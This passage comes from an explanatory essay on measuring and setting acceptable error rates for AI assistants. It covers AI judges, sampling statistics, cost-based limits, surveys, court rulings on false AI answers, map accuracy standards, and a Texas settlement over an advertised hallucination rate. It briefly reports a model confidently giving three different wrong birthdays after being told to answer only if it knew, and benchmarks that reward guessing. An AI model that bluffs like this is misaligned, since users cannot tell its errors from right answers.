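The table compares the margins of error for a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. All three methods use the same 1,000 hand-checked answers, and the last two add the 100,000 AI verdicts:

| Method | True error rate of 8% | True error rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts only | ±1.7 points | ±0.6 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±1.3 points | ±1.2 points |
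| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points |

When 8% of answers are wrong, the AI verdicts are quite useful. At 1%, the correction formula makes the estimate about half as precise as it would be without the judge, and prediction-powered inference improves precision very little. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the square of its correlation with human verdicts is at least 0.4, and considers anything below 0.2 too poor. For the judge in the table, the squared correlation is 0.62 at an error rate of 8% but only 0.20 at 1%, so a judge that was useful for last year's assistant may be nearly useless for a more accurate one.

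Lee and colleagues tested how well seven AI judges predicted which chatbot answers people prefer. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human checking alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

The older correction has the advantage of remaining valid even if the hand-checked answers contain a different share of errors from the audited answers, provided the judge behaves the same way on both. Prediction-powered inference requires the hand-checked answers to be a random sample of the audited ones. Arawjo's software doesn't allow this method with fewer than 15 human verdicts, but at an error rate of 8%, 15 answers would contain about one error. Auditors who study rare errors need at least hundreds of human verdicts.

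### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Both methods treat the human verdicts as correct, but people miss errors too. Two reviewers who check the same text separately can estimate how many they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other 15, with 10 found by both. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, which suggests a detection rate of two thirds. If 20 errors are two thirds of the total, there are 30:

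total = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

Between them, the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five remain. Weisstein explains in *Proofreading Mistakes* that the mathematician George Pólya proposed this method for proofreaders. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many bugs remain after an inspection.

The estimate is rough because the counts are so small. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a version with a margin of error, which for these counts yields a total of 29.5, with an interval from 23 to 36. The reviewers have already found 25, so the plausible range is 25 to 36.

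The method assumes that the reviewers work independently, meaning that whether one finds an error doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. This assumption often fails even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are easier to spot than others. Suppose a text has 20 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer will find about 22 errors, and about 17 of them will be errors the other also finds. The formula gives a total of about 29, less than half the actual 60. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, written for volunteers who digitize books, warns of the same underestimate.

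False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high, because two reviewers seldom invent the same error. If two of the first reviewer's 20 errors and three of the second's 15 were not errors, the estimate should have been 22 rather than 30. Someone therefore has to confirm the reported errors before anyone applies the formula.

AI reviewers are especially unlikely to be independent. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have done so on fewer than one. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

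number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

which here is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5, and that using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the shared errors. Two AI reviewers that mostly find the same errors may both be thorough, or they may both be missing the same ones.

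### Pass or fail

Sometimes the auditor only has to decide whether a system is good enough. Manufacturers have long tested batches of goods by acceptance sampling, in which they inspect a fixed number of items and accept the batch if they find no more than a set number of defects. An auditor could check 300 answers and pass the system if at most four are wrong. The chance of passing depends on the true error rate, and a larger sample separates good systems from bad ones more sharply:

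| True error rate | 300 answers, at most 4 wrong | 1,200 answers, at most 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% pass | over 99% pass |
| 1% | 82% pass | 99% pass |
| 2% | 28% pass | 24% pass |
| 3% | 5% pass | under 1% pass |

The test with 300 answers is good at rejecting systems with a 3% error rate, but passing it doesn't show that a system's error rate is below 1%. To show that with 95% confidence, a system would have to get all 300 answers right. A system with an error rate of 0.5% would pass that stricter test only 22% of the time. Whoever sets the rule has to decide how many good systems to fail to keep out bad ones, or pay for a bigger sample.

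An imperfect judge can ruin this kind of test. If the judge from the earlier examples grades a system with a true error rate of 1%, it will flag about 3.9% of the answers, and the system will have less than a 1% chance of getting four flags or fewer out of 300. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit on true errors into a limit on flags:

limit on flags = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × limit on errors

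For an error limit of 3%, this is 3% + 0.87 × 3% = 5.6%. They then set the pass mark somewhat lower to allow for chance and for uncertainty in the judge's measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Without that margin, a system exactly at the limit would pass about half the time.

### Repeated runs and changing models

Asking an assistant each question several times shows how consistent it is, but repeats add less information than new questions would. If 100 questions are asked 10 times each and the correlation between repeats is 0.8, then by the formula used for judges' votes, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 122, independent answers. An interval calculated as if all 1,000 were independent would be almost three times too narrow.

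*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used 9,000 answers per model from only 90 prompts. As with the GAO's six questions about Medicare, repeating the same questions can't show how a model would do on others.

Retesting only the questions on which a system did worst will probably raise its average score even if nothing has changed, because some of the low scores were bad luck. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own results, in which all six retested models improved. A company that reports fewer errors on questions its previous model got wrong should also test both models on a fresh random sample of questions.

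Updates to the assistant shorten the time a result stays useful. If an auditor collects 3,000 answers with no serious errors but the company replaces the model halfway through, only 1,500 of them come from the new version, and the upper limit on its rate of serious errors is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000.

The AI judge can change too, and a stricter judge will make an unchanged assistant look worse. When Pinterest's figures move sharply, its staff rerun the judge on the same items and send the most influential ones to human experts before accepting the change as real. Auditors of assistants could run a similar check by keeping a fixed set of old answers with human verdicts and having every new version of the judge grade them.

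## From a human baseline to a target

An audit can show that an assistant's error rate is below 2%, but not whether 2% is the right limit. The company or regulator that sets the limit could copy a target set for people, demand something better, or ignore human performance and start from the harm that errors do. One target set for people was the IRS's 2005 goal of 81% accuracy at its tax offices, which would have left almost one answer in five wrong.

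### Matching or beating a human source

The simplest rule is that an assistant should be wrong no more often than the human source it replaces. The argument is that people already accept the human source's errors, and that an error from an assistant does no more harm than the same error from a person. If the two are equally reliable on a user's questions, the user loses nothing by switching to the assistant.

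The weak point in the argument for matching is the claim that people accept the errors. Taxpayers, for example, have no other tax office to ask. An assistant that matched the IRS's 2005 rate of wrong answers would mislead one taxpayer in five. Supporters of matching can reply that the baseline is only a minimum, because moving taxpayers to a source that is wrong more often would make things worse, whatever accuracy they deserve. That is a good reason to reject an assistant with a 30% error rate, but not to be content with a 20% one.

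A stricter rule requires the assistant to beat the human source by a margin, for example by making half as many errors. The margin protects users if the baseline is inaccurate, as *Nature*'s figure for Britannica may well be, or if a new system makes kinds of mistakes that nobody tested for.

But a margin can also cause errors. Suppose advisers are wrong 10% of the time and an assistant 8%. If the assistant must reach 5% before people can use it, they have to keep asking the advisers, and they get 20 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions than the assistant would give. The easiest margin to defend is the one needed to rule out chance. When each source answers a different set of 1,000 questions, the two-point gap in this example is too small to do so. Anyone who wants a larger margin should explain why an assistant's errors do more harm than a person's.

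### What an error costs

The cost of a mistake gives a limit that doesn't depend on how well people happen to do. Suppose a right answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one costs *h*, and no answer is worth nothing. If the chance of error is *e*, the average value of answering is

(1 − e) × b − e × h

This is above zero only if

e < b ÷ (b + h)

If the harm *h* from a wrong answer is 19 times the benefit *b* from a right one, the break-even error rate is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Someone curious about when a museum opened may lose only as much from a wrong year as they would gain from the right one, so the break-even rate is 50%. For a medicine dose, *h* could be thousands of times *b*.

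In OpenAI's paper on why language models hallucinate, Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule with the same trade-off. The tester tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with confidence *p* can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. If the penalty equals *h* ÷ *b*, then *t* is *h* ÷ (*b* + *h*), so the model should answer only when its chance of error is below *b* ÷ (*b* + *h*), the break-even rate. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a *t* of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

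The size of the penalty can change which model looks better. The last two columns of this table score Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience, assuming that Gemini got 45% of the questions right, the lowest figure that fits Voss's report:

| Cost of a wrong answer (right answer = 1) | Confidence needed | Break-even error rate | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
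| 0 | 0% | 100% | 79 | 45 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 67 | 43 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 43 | 38 |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | −29 | 24 |
| 19 | 95% | 5% | −149 | 1 |

Fable is ahead until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 3.5 times the credit for a right one. In the last two rows, a model that never answered would score higher than Fable. But neither model was told the penalty, and Fable might have abstained more often if it had been given this information.

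Most tests use the first row. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. A model scores best on such a test by always guessing, however unsure it is. Some exams for people, including India's JEE, subtract marks for wrong answers, and candidates are told this in advance.

A model may not follow a threshold even when given one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B, with no threshold in its instructions, answered whenever its confidence was above about 39%. By the formula above, it was acting as if the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.63 times the reward for a right one. When given a threshold, the model adjusted to it, but gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have.

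The break-even rate applies to each answer, so it is a poor target for the average error rate. Suppose *h* is 19 times *b*, and an assistant gets 1,000 questions. It has a 1% chance of error on 900 and a 40% chance on the other 100. If it answers them all, it makes about 49 errors, which meets a 5% limit, and its answers are worth 951 − (49 × 19), or 20 points. If it declines the 100 hard questions, it makes about 9 errors, and its answers are worth 891 − (9 × 19), or 720 points. An assistant can therefore meet the target while giving 100 answers it should have declined to give.

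Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalties based on real harm would be ideal but call them impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. A wrong dose that barely affects one patient may kill another. This makes an exact figure very hard to set, but a rough one is often enough, since it matters much less whether *h* is three or four times *b* than whether it is three or 3,000 times. Anyone who sets an error limit also has to choose a penalty, because every limit implies one. Limiting each answer's chance of error to 2% in effect treats a wrong answer as 49 times as bad as a right one is good.

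### What the user would otherwise do

The formula treats an abstention as worth nothing, which is true if the user then drops the question. Many users will ask someone else instead. If the other source is wrong at a rate of *e₀*, and consulting it costs the user *c* in time, money and trouble, the assistant is the better choice when

e < e₀ + c ÷ (b + h)

Suppose again that *h* is 19 times *b*, that an adviser is wrong 3% of the time, and that calling one costs a fifth of what a right answer is worth. The limit on the assistant's error rate is then 3% + (0.2 ÷ 20), or 4%. So the rule that an assistant should do better than the source the user would otherwise consult is a version of the cost rule, with a small allowance for convenience.

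The acceptable error rate is much higher for people who would otherwise guess. Someone who has to file a tax return needs some answer. If they would guess wrong half the time, an assistant that is wrong 30% of the time still helps them, even though that is six times the 5% error rate at which answering does as much harm as good for someone who could drop the question. Refusing to answer would therefore harm them, and an audit that counts only false statements would miss that harm.

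Users have different alternatives, which causes a problem for this rule. Suppose 1,000 people each have one question. Without an assistant, 300 of them would call an adviser who is wrong 5% of the time, and the other 700 would guess and be wrong 40% of the time, for a total of 295 wrong answers. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time would reduce the total to 100, but the 300 who had an adviser would go from 15 wrong answers to 30. A company could correctly cite the lower total, while a critic could correctly cite the increase for those 300. Setting a limit for each group would reveal that increase, and the assistant could then tell people who have access to an adviser to use one.

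The alternative can also change because of the assistant. If people use the assistant instead of calling a help line and the line closes, an assistant that was worse than the help line becomes better than anything its users have left. A target tied to the alternative would then loosen, so it would be safer to fix the baseline when the assistant is introduced.

### What people say they would accept

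None of these formulas distinguishes between a person's mistake and a machine's, but many people do. On the first day that a Copenhagen hospital used an AI program to assess knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, the program misclassified the first patient. The team then asked staff at a morning conference what error rates would be acceptable for people and for AI in this task. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report average answers of 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*

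Neither the program nor the staff would have met the limit for AI. The program was wrong 13% of the time in an earlier test, and human readers disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases.

The 44 answers behind the 6.8% average varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. The averages also exclude one person who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have affected their answers about AI.

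An earlier and larger study, *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, found similar attitudes among specialists. Of about 630 respondents, 64% said that an AI system for disease screening would have to outperform the average specialist, and 80% said the same of a system that helps specialists with a diagnosis. In effect, they wanted AI to beat people by a margin, though most did not insist that it beat the best specialist.

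Patients' views are less consistent. In interviews for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer. They accepted that humans make mistakes, but most expected healthcare technology to make none. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked combinations of features such as the error rate, who made the decision, and whether anyone checked it. They cared most about the error rate and the check. They cared much less whether a human or an AI made the decision, although several wrote that AI should not be used at all.

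One possible explanation is that people apply a double standard when asked about it directly, but mostly drop it when keeping it means giving up accuracy. The studies involved different people and diseases, so this is only a guess. If it's right, Lenskjold's 6.8% overstates how strict people would be when a stricter limit meant a longer wait or more mistakes. Lenskjold and colleagues concluded that AI need not have a lower limit if it maintains reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments.

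### Scale and shared errors

A double standard could still be justified if an assistant's errors do more harm, and the usual argument for this is scale. Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026) points out that at Google's size even a small error rate could mean millions of wrong answers.

But scale multiplies the right answers too. If it's worth answering one question with a given chance of error, it's worth answering a billion like it. Scale matters more for how much a company should spend on accuracy. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 4% prevents 10 wrong answers a year for an office that answers 1,000 questions a year, and 10 million for an assistant that answers a billion. *Defective Information* (Reutiman, 2012) describes the standard economic theory of product safety, in which a manufacturer invests in care until any further spending would cost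 more than the accidents it prevents. By this reasoning, a popular assistant should have a much lower error rate than a small office, because the cost of each improvement is spread over many more answers. The target should therefore be below the break-even rate, which is the highest error rate worth accepting.

Another argument is that an assistant can give the same wrong answer to everyone. If 1,000 people each ask a different adviser the same question, and the advisers err independently 5% of the time, 50 people will get a wrong answer, give or take a dozen or so. If they all ask one assistant that is wrong on 5% of questions and always gives the same answer, there is a 95% chance that nobody is misled and a 5% chance that all 1,000 are.

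The average is 50 in both cases. If the harm to each person doesn't depend on how many others are misled, shared errors do no more total harm than independent ones, so they don't justify a stricter limit.

Sometimes the harm to each person does depend on how many are misled. An election office can probably help 50 voters who arrive on the wrong day, but perhaps not 1,000. If total harm grew with the square of the number misled, the assistant would do about 20 times as much harm on average as the advisers, and its error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.25% to match them. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that shared errors can matter a great deal for subjects such as voting, where many people act on the same information at once.

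A second opinion also doesn't help when it shares the first one's errors. If two independent advisers are each wrong 5% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, and if they disagree, the user knows to keep checking. Asking the same assistant again leaves the chance of error at 5%. Similarly, two of the women in the Swedish interviews said that systematic errors by an AI could be catastrophic, whereas one radiologist who missed a few cancers in a day would do limited damage.

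Real advisers and assistants differ less than the example suggests. IRS employees in different offices made the same mistake about injured spouse relief, and an error in their manual could mislead all of them. By the formula for judges' votes, 1,000 advisers whose errors have an average correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. Assistants don't always give the same answer to the same question. For example, identical searches can produce different AI Overviews. Before using shared errors to justify a stricter limit, an auditor should measure them for both sources by asking many advisers the same questions and asking the assistant each question many times.

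### Hidden doubt and slow repair

A person who isn't sure often sounds unsure, but an assistant may give a wrong answer in the same tone as a right one. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

This affects the limit because users can't discard a wrong answer they don't notice. If *h* is 19 times *b* and users believe every error, the break-even rate is 5%. If an adviser's hesitation leads callers to discard half the wrong answers without harm, the average harm from an error falls to 9.5 times *b*, and the break-even rate rises to about 9.5%. That would justify a limit for the assistant of about half the adviser's, although hesitation will also make callers doubt some right answers.

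Users don't seem to do much to compensate for the missing signs of doubt. According to Pew Research figures cited by Malwarebytes, people click on an ordinary search result about 15% of the time without an AI Overview and about 8% of the time with one. Some who don't click may have found what they wanted, but fewer people will see a page that contradicts the Overview.

However, encyclopedias don't usually signal doubt either. The featured article's wrong end date for a politician's term was worded as confidently as the rest of the article. Hidden doubt is therefore a reason to hold assistants to a stricter limit than tax advisers, but not than Britannica. A company could also address hidden doubt by making the assistant flag uncertain answers. This would be better than a lower limit because it would help users with the errors that remain.

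The last argument for a stricter limit is that nobody outside the company can correct an assistant, whereas readers can edit Wikipedia. In a German case, Google did not correct false statements in AI Overviews about two publishers even after they sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026).

In principle, assistants should have an advantage in fixing errors, since one update reaches every user at once, while a schoolbook with a known error may stay in use for years. But the company first has to find the error and make sure the update doesn't cause others. Lenskjold and colleagues point out that approved medical AI programs are usually locked, so they give the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. There is little evidence on how quickly companies fix factual errors in assistants.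 A target could include a deadline for repairs, as Texas does with its proposed fines for textbook publishers. An error that misleads 1,000 people a day does ten times as much harm if it takes 30 days to fix as if it takes three.

### Mushrooms and flight charts

Courts have dealt with harm caused by errors in reference works for decades. In 1988 two people in California relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book.

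In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (Sneed, 1991), a federal appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs. It held that product liability law covers physical things, not the ideas in a book, and that a publisher has no duty to check its books for accuracy. The judges feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every harmful mistake, and accepted that "words and ideas have wings we cannot clip". They also refused to require a warning label, because a publisher would have to check the text to know what to warn about. Bexis (2023) calls the ruling the most widely followed decision of its kind.

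Courts treated the flight charts of Jeppesen & Company very differently. Jeppesen turned official data about airports into charts that pilots used to land. In one case, which Reutiman describes, every number on a chart for Las Vegas was correct, but the drawing gave a misleading impression of them. An appeals court agreed that the chart was a defective product, though it overturned the award against Jeppesen. In another case, a chart wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at an airport in West Virginia. Judge Davis upheld the jury's verdicts against the company for the deaths in a 1975 crash.

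*Spatial Products* (2008), a post on a law blog, summarizes a 1985 ruling that Jeppesen was liable for a chart even though the error was in the government's landing procedure. The court noted that Jeppesen had instructed staff in its own manual to research each procedure, so it had some ability to catch the mistake.

*Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (Gates, 1985) may be the most instructive case. A plane flying at about 2,140 feet on a snowy night hit a 2,257-foot hill near an airport in New York State. Jeppesen's chart left out that hill but showed a lower one nearby, at 1,991 feet. A jury found that the crew had been negligent and that Jeppesen had not. The appeals court sent the case back because the jury should also have considered whether the chart was defective, even if the company had been careful. To decide that, a jury would weigh the severity and likelihood of the danger against the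 cost and drawbacks of a safer design. This test is close to the cost rule, and adding the hill to the chart would have cost almost nothing.

In *Winter*, the readers argued that a mushroom guide was like a flight chart. Sneed replied that a chart is like a compass, while the guide is like a book about how to use one. Reutiman understandably finds this unpersuasive, since charts and mushroom guides both describe the natural world to people doing something dangerous, and are useful only if accurate. Sneed also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a compass, so the decision doesn't settle how a US court should treat an AI assistant.

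None of these rulings sets an acceptable error rate, but they suggest how liability can affect incentives. Suppose a company earns a tenth of what a right answer is worth to the user but pays the full cost of every wrong one, and *h* is again 19 times *b*. Its own break-even error rate is 0.1 ÷ 19.1, or about 0.5%. It would refuse to answer many questions with an error rate between 0.5% and 5%, although its users would be better off with an answer. If the company pays nothing for errors, it has an incentive to answer everything. The fear in *Winter* was reasonable, but the ruling left readers to bear all the harm.

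### Rulings on false AI answers

In 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The Overviews had linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with disreputable companies. Google argued that it wasn't responsible for third parties' content, and that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments. It held that an Overview is Google's own statement because Google's system evaluates the sources and summarizes them in new words. It ordered Google to stop repeating the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs.

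ASIS International adds that the court found a disclaimer insufficient and noted that only Google could correct the system. So the court relied on two of the reasons for holding AI to a stricter limit: users can't see how uncertain an answer is, and errors are hard to correct. The ruling is a temporary injunction, issued on May 28 according to Search Engine Journal. Google said it would appeal.

A Chinese court was more lenient. In June 2025 a user asked an AI app about a university, and it generated a description of a campus that didn't exist, then a promise to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the case in January 2026, according to the lawyer Ivy Liang. Sixth Tone reports that the court classed the answer as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault and that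 the error had caused him actual harm. Like the judges in *Winter*, the court worried that liability without fault would hold back innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

The two rulings don't necessarily conflict. The Munich publishers complained about false statements that damaged their reputations, while the man in Hangzhou had asked the question himself and could not show a loss. A user misled by an AI Overview about a tax credit would be more like the man in Hangzhou, and the German ruling doesn't establish that such a user could recover the money. In the United States, Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) described litigation over false AI statements as still emerging.

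### Negligent falsehoods

The Hangzhou court's requirement of fault resembles a standard that Owain Evans and colleagues had proposed for AI itself. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a negligent falsehood as a statement that is "unacceptably likely to be false", when the AI system should have been able to realize this. It calls a system truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods, especially negligent ones.

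This standard separates negligent errors from other errors, which an ordinary error rate counts together. When an AI Overview reported no record of Yo-Yo Ma in the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the error was negligent because the Overview had linked to the website that listed him. The statement would still have been false, but not negligent, if every available source had left him out.

A model can fail this standard even when its answer is correct. If it guesses a person's birthday at random, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the answer is unacceptably likely to be false even when it turns out to be true. An audit that checks only whether answers are true would count that lucky guess as a success.

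The break-even rate can be used to put a number on "unacceptably likely". If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, a statement with more than a 5% chance of being false is unacceptable for a user who could leave the question open. Deciding what the assistant could feasibly have known is harder. An auditor can check whether the right answer was in the sources the assistant retrieved, or ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. But a company could make fewer errors count as negligent by giving its assistant worse sources, since the assistant would then have less chance of knowing it was wrong. A limit on negligent falsehoods therefore has to come with a limit on all errors, including those the assistant could not have detected.

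## What companies should disclose, and who should check it

A target only helps readers if someone measures whether a product meets it and publishes the result. American mapmakers have dealt with this problem for decades, because a user can't see which features on a map are in the wrong place. Federal agencies have tried two different ways of disclosing how accurate their maps are.

### Two accuracy rules for maps

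The older rule, from 1947, sets a pass mark. Under the *United States National Map Accuracy Standards*, published by the US Geological Survey (USGS), a map can carry a statement of compliance if no more than 10% of the tested points are off by more than a set distance. For maps at a scale of 1:20,000 or smaller, that distance is a fiftieth of an inch on the printed sheet, which according to USGS is 40 feet on the ground for the common 1:24,000 map. Testers use only points that anyone could find again, such as road junctions, and compare them with a more accurate survey.

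The agency that makes the maps also tests them and decides which ones to test. A map that fails must not mention the standard, so if a map doesn't mention it, the user can't tell whether the map failed or nobody tested it.

The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Geospatial Positioning Accuracy Standards Part 3* (1998) has no pass mark. The mapmaker compares at least 20 points with an independent survey and publishes a distance that should cover the errors of 95% of positions on the map. (The standard calls this a "95% confidence level", but it is a share of positions and not a confidence interval for an error rate.) If errors follow a bell curve and are about the same size in both directions, the distance is

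accuracy figure = 1.73 × √(average squared error)

The committee's example is a 1:24,000 map of Crider, Kentucky. Testers checked 25 points, and the formula gave 35 feet. Only one point was off by more than 35 feet. Its error was about 43 feet, which also exceeded the 1947 limit of 40 feet, so the map would have passed the older test with 4% of its points out of place. A mapmaker with these measurements would therefore report "complies" under the older rule and "35 feet" under the newer one.

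The published figure is more useful because people can compare it with others. MnGeo, Minnesota's mapping office, describes a project that plotted facilities from satellite positioning data onto a digital map and found some of them in the middle of lakes. The satellite receivers were accurate only to within 300 feet, while the map was presumably accurate to within 167 feet because it complied with the 1947 standard. Without those figures, most people would have blamed the map, which came from a paper original.

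The 1998 standard has two other good features. If parts of a dataset differ in accuracy, the mapmaker must give a separate figure for each where possible. The label also shows whether the map was tested or only made by a method known to produce a certain accuracy.

After the change, there was no longer a clear verdict, because the Federal Geographic Data Committee left agencies and users to decide what was accurate enough for their purposes. That is reasonable for a surveyor but less so for a hiker. The figure also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. A user of the Kentucky map knows that about one position in 20 may be off by more than 35 feet, but not whether it is off by 40 feet or 4,000. A similar figure for an AI assistant would not show how bad its most serious errors were.

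Neither rule requires much testing. On the Kentucky map, one of the 25 points tested was off by more than 40 feet. The true share of such points could be anywhere from about 1% to 20%, so the test can't show that the map is within the 10% limit.

ASPRS (2023), the professional society for aerial mapping, has since changed the rules again, replacing the 95% figure with the average error. LIDAR Magazine's *Overview of the ASPRS Positional Accuracy Standards for Digital Geospatial Data* explains that the 95% figure confused lay readers and added nothing. USGS's *Adopt updated accuracy standards* lists other changes, including a minimum of 30 test points. Mapmakers must now also include the check survey's own errors, and an auditor of AI answers should likewise allow for the judge's mistakes.

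A company has to disclose much more than a mapmaker before outsiders can check its assistant's accuracy figure, because the assistant's answers vary from user to user and change with each update. Anyone who doubts a map's figure can measure the same road junctions again.

### Accuracy rules in the EU and China

The European Union's AI Act takes the 1998 approach for the systems it classes as high-risk. Companies must design these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article doesn't set a numerical level or specify a metric, so a company could presumably choose a benchmark on which its product scores well.

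The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and a year later for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In July 2026 the EU published an amendment that simplified how the Act takes effect, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

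Whether a general assistant is high-risk depends on how its maker presents its purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless the company consistently excludes the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Companies classify their own systems, supervised by national authorities.

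On that reading, a company that sells an assistant as a helper for everything would have to declare the assistant's accuracy. But the guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, and a company could avoid the rule by describing its product differently. Users also might not learn from the declaration how reliable the assistant is on everyday questions, because how well it ranks job applicants, for example, is a poor guide to how often it gets a museum's opening date wrong.

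China has numerical pass rates, but they mostly cover risks other than factual error. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. In its suggested test, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions chosen at random from a bank of at least 2,000. At least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks, which include inciting people to subvert the state, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy.

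One of the 31 is "false and harmful information". Another is ordinary inaccuracy, but only if it is gross and the service is sensitive, such as one that provides medical or financial information. A bank of 2,000 questions could meet the minimums with 50 about the first and 20 about the second. A sample of 1,000 would then contain about 35 of these 70. A model could fail all of them and still pass, since the standard allows 100 failures.

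For accuracy in general, the standard requires only technical measures to reduce errors. The suggested check is whether the company's documents describe them. A 90% pass rate under this standard therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the answers are true.

The Chinese standard's paired limits on refusals would work well for factual accuracy. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and at most 5% of a set it should answer. The second set covers sensitive subjects such as China's political system and history. Any limit on factual errors needs a similar limit on abstentions, because otherwise a company could meet the error limit by having its assistant decline every hard question.

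### An advertised error rate of 1 in 100,000

In the United States, advertising a false accuracy figure can break consumer protection law. Dallas-based Pieces Technologies sells hospitals an AI product that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces after an investigation found that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product.

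Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) notes that the company paid nothing. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the error rate was accurate.

By the 3/n rule, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 have one. If it found one severe error, it would have to check about 474,000 in total. If a clinician needs five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A company that had checked 10,000 summaries and found no severe errors could claim only a rate below 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the advertised limit.

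These figures also hold only if the clinician notices every severe error. If the clinician misses half of them, the company needs about 600,000 clean summaries. An AI judge could read that many, but someone would first have to measure how many severe errors it misses.

The unit matters just as much. The advertised rate, as the attorney general quoted it, gives no unit for the 100,000. If the unit is claims, and a summary contains 50 of them, the limit is one severe error in every 2,000 summaries. A large hospital might produce that many in a few weeks. Testing the rate would also require far fewer summaries, since 6,000 contain 300,000 claims, though more would need checking if errors clustered in a few summaries.

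WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes what Pieces agreed to do. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its AI's output, it must either define the measure and explain the calculation, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses.

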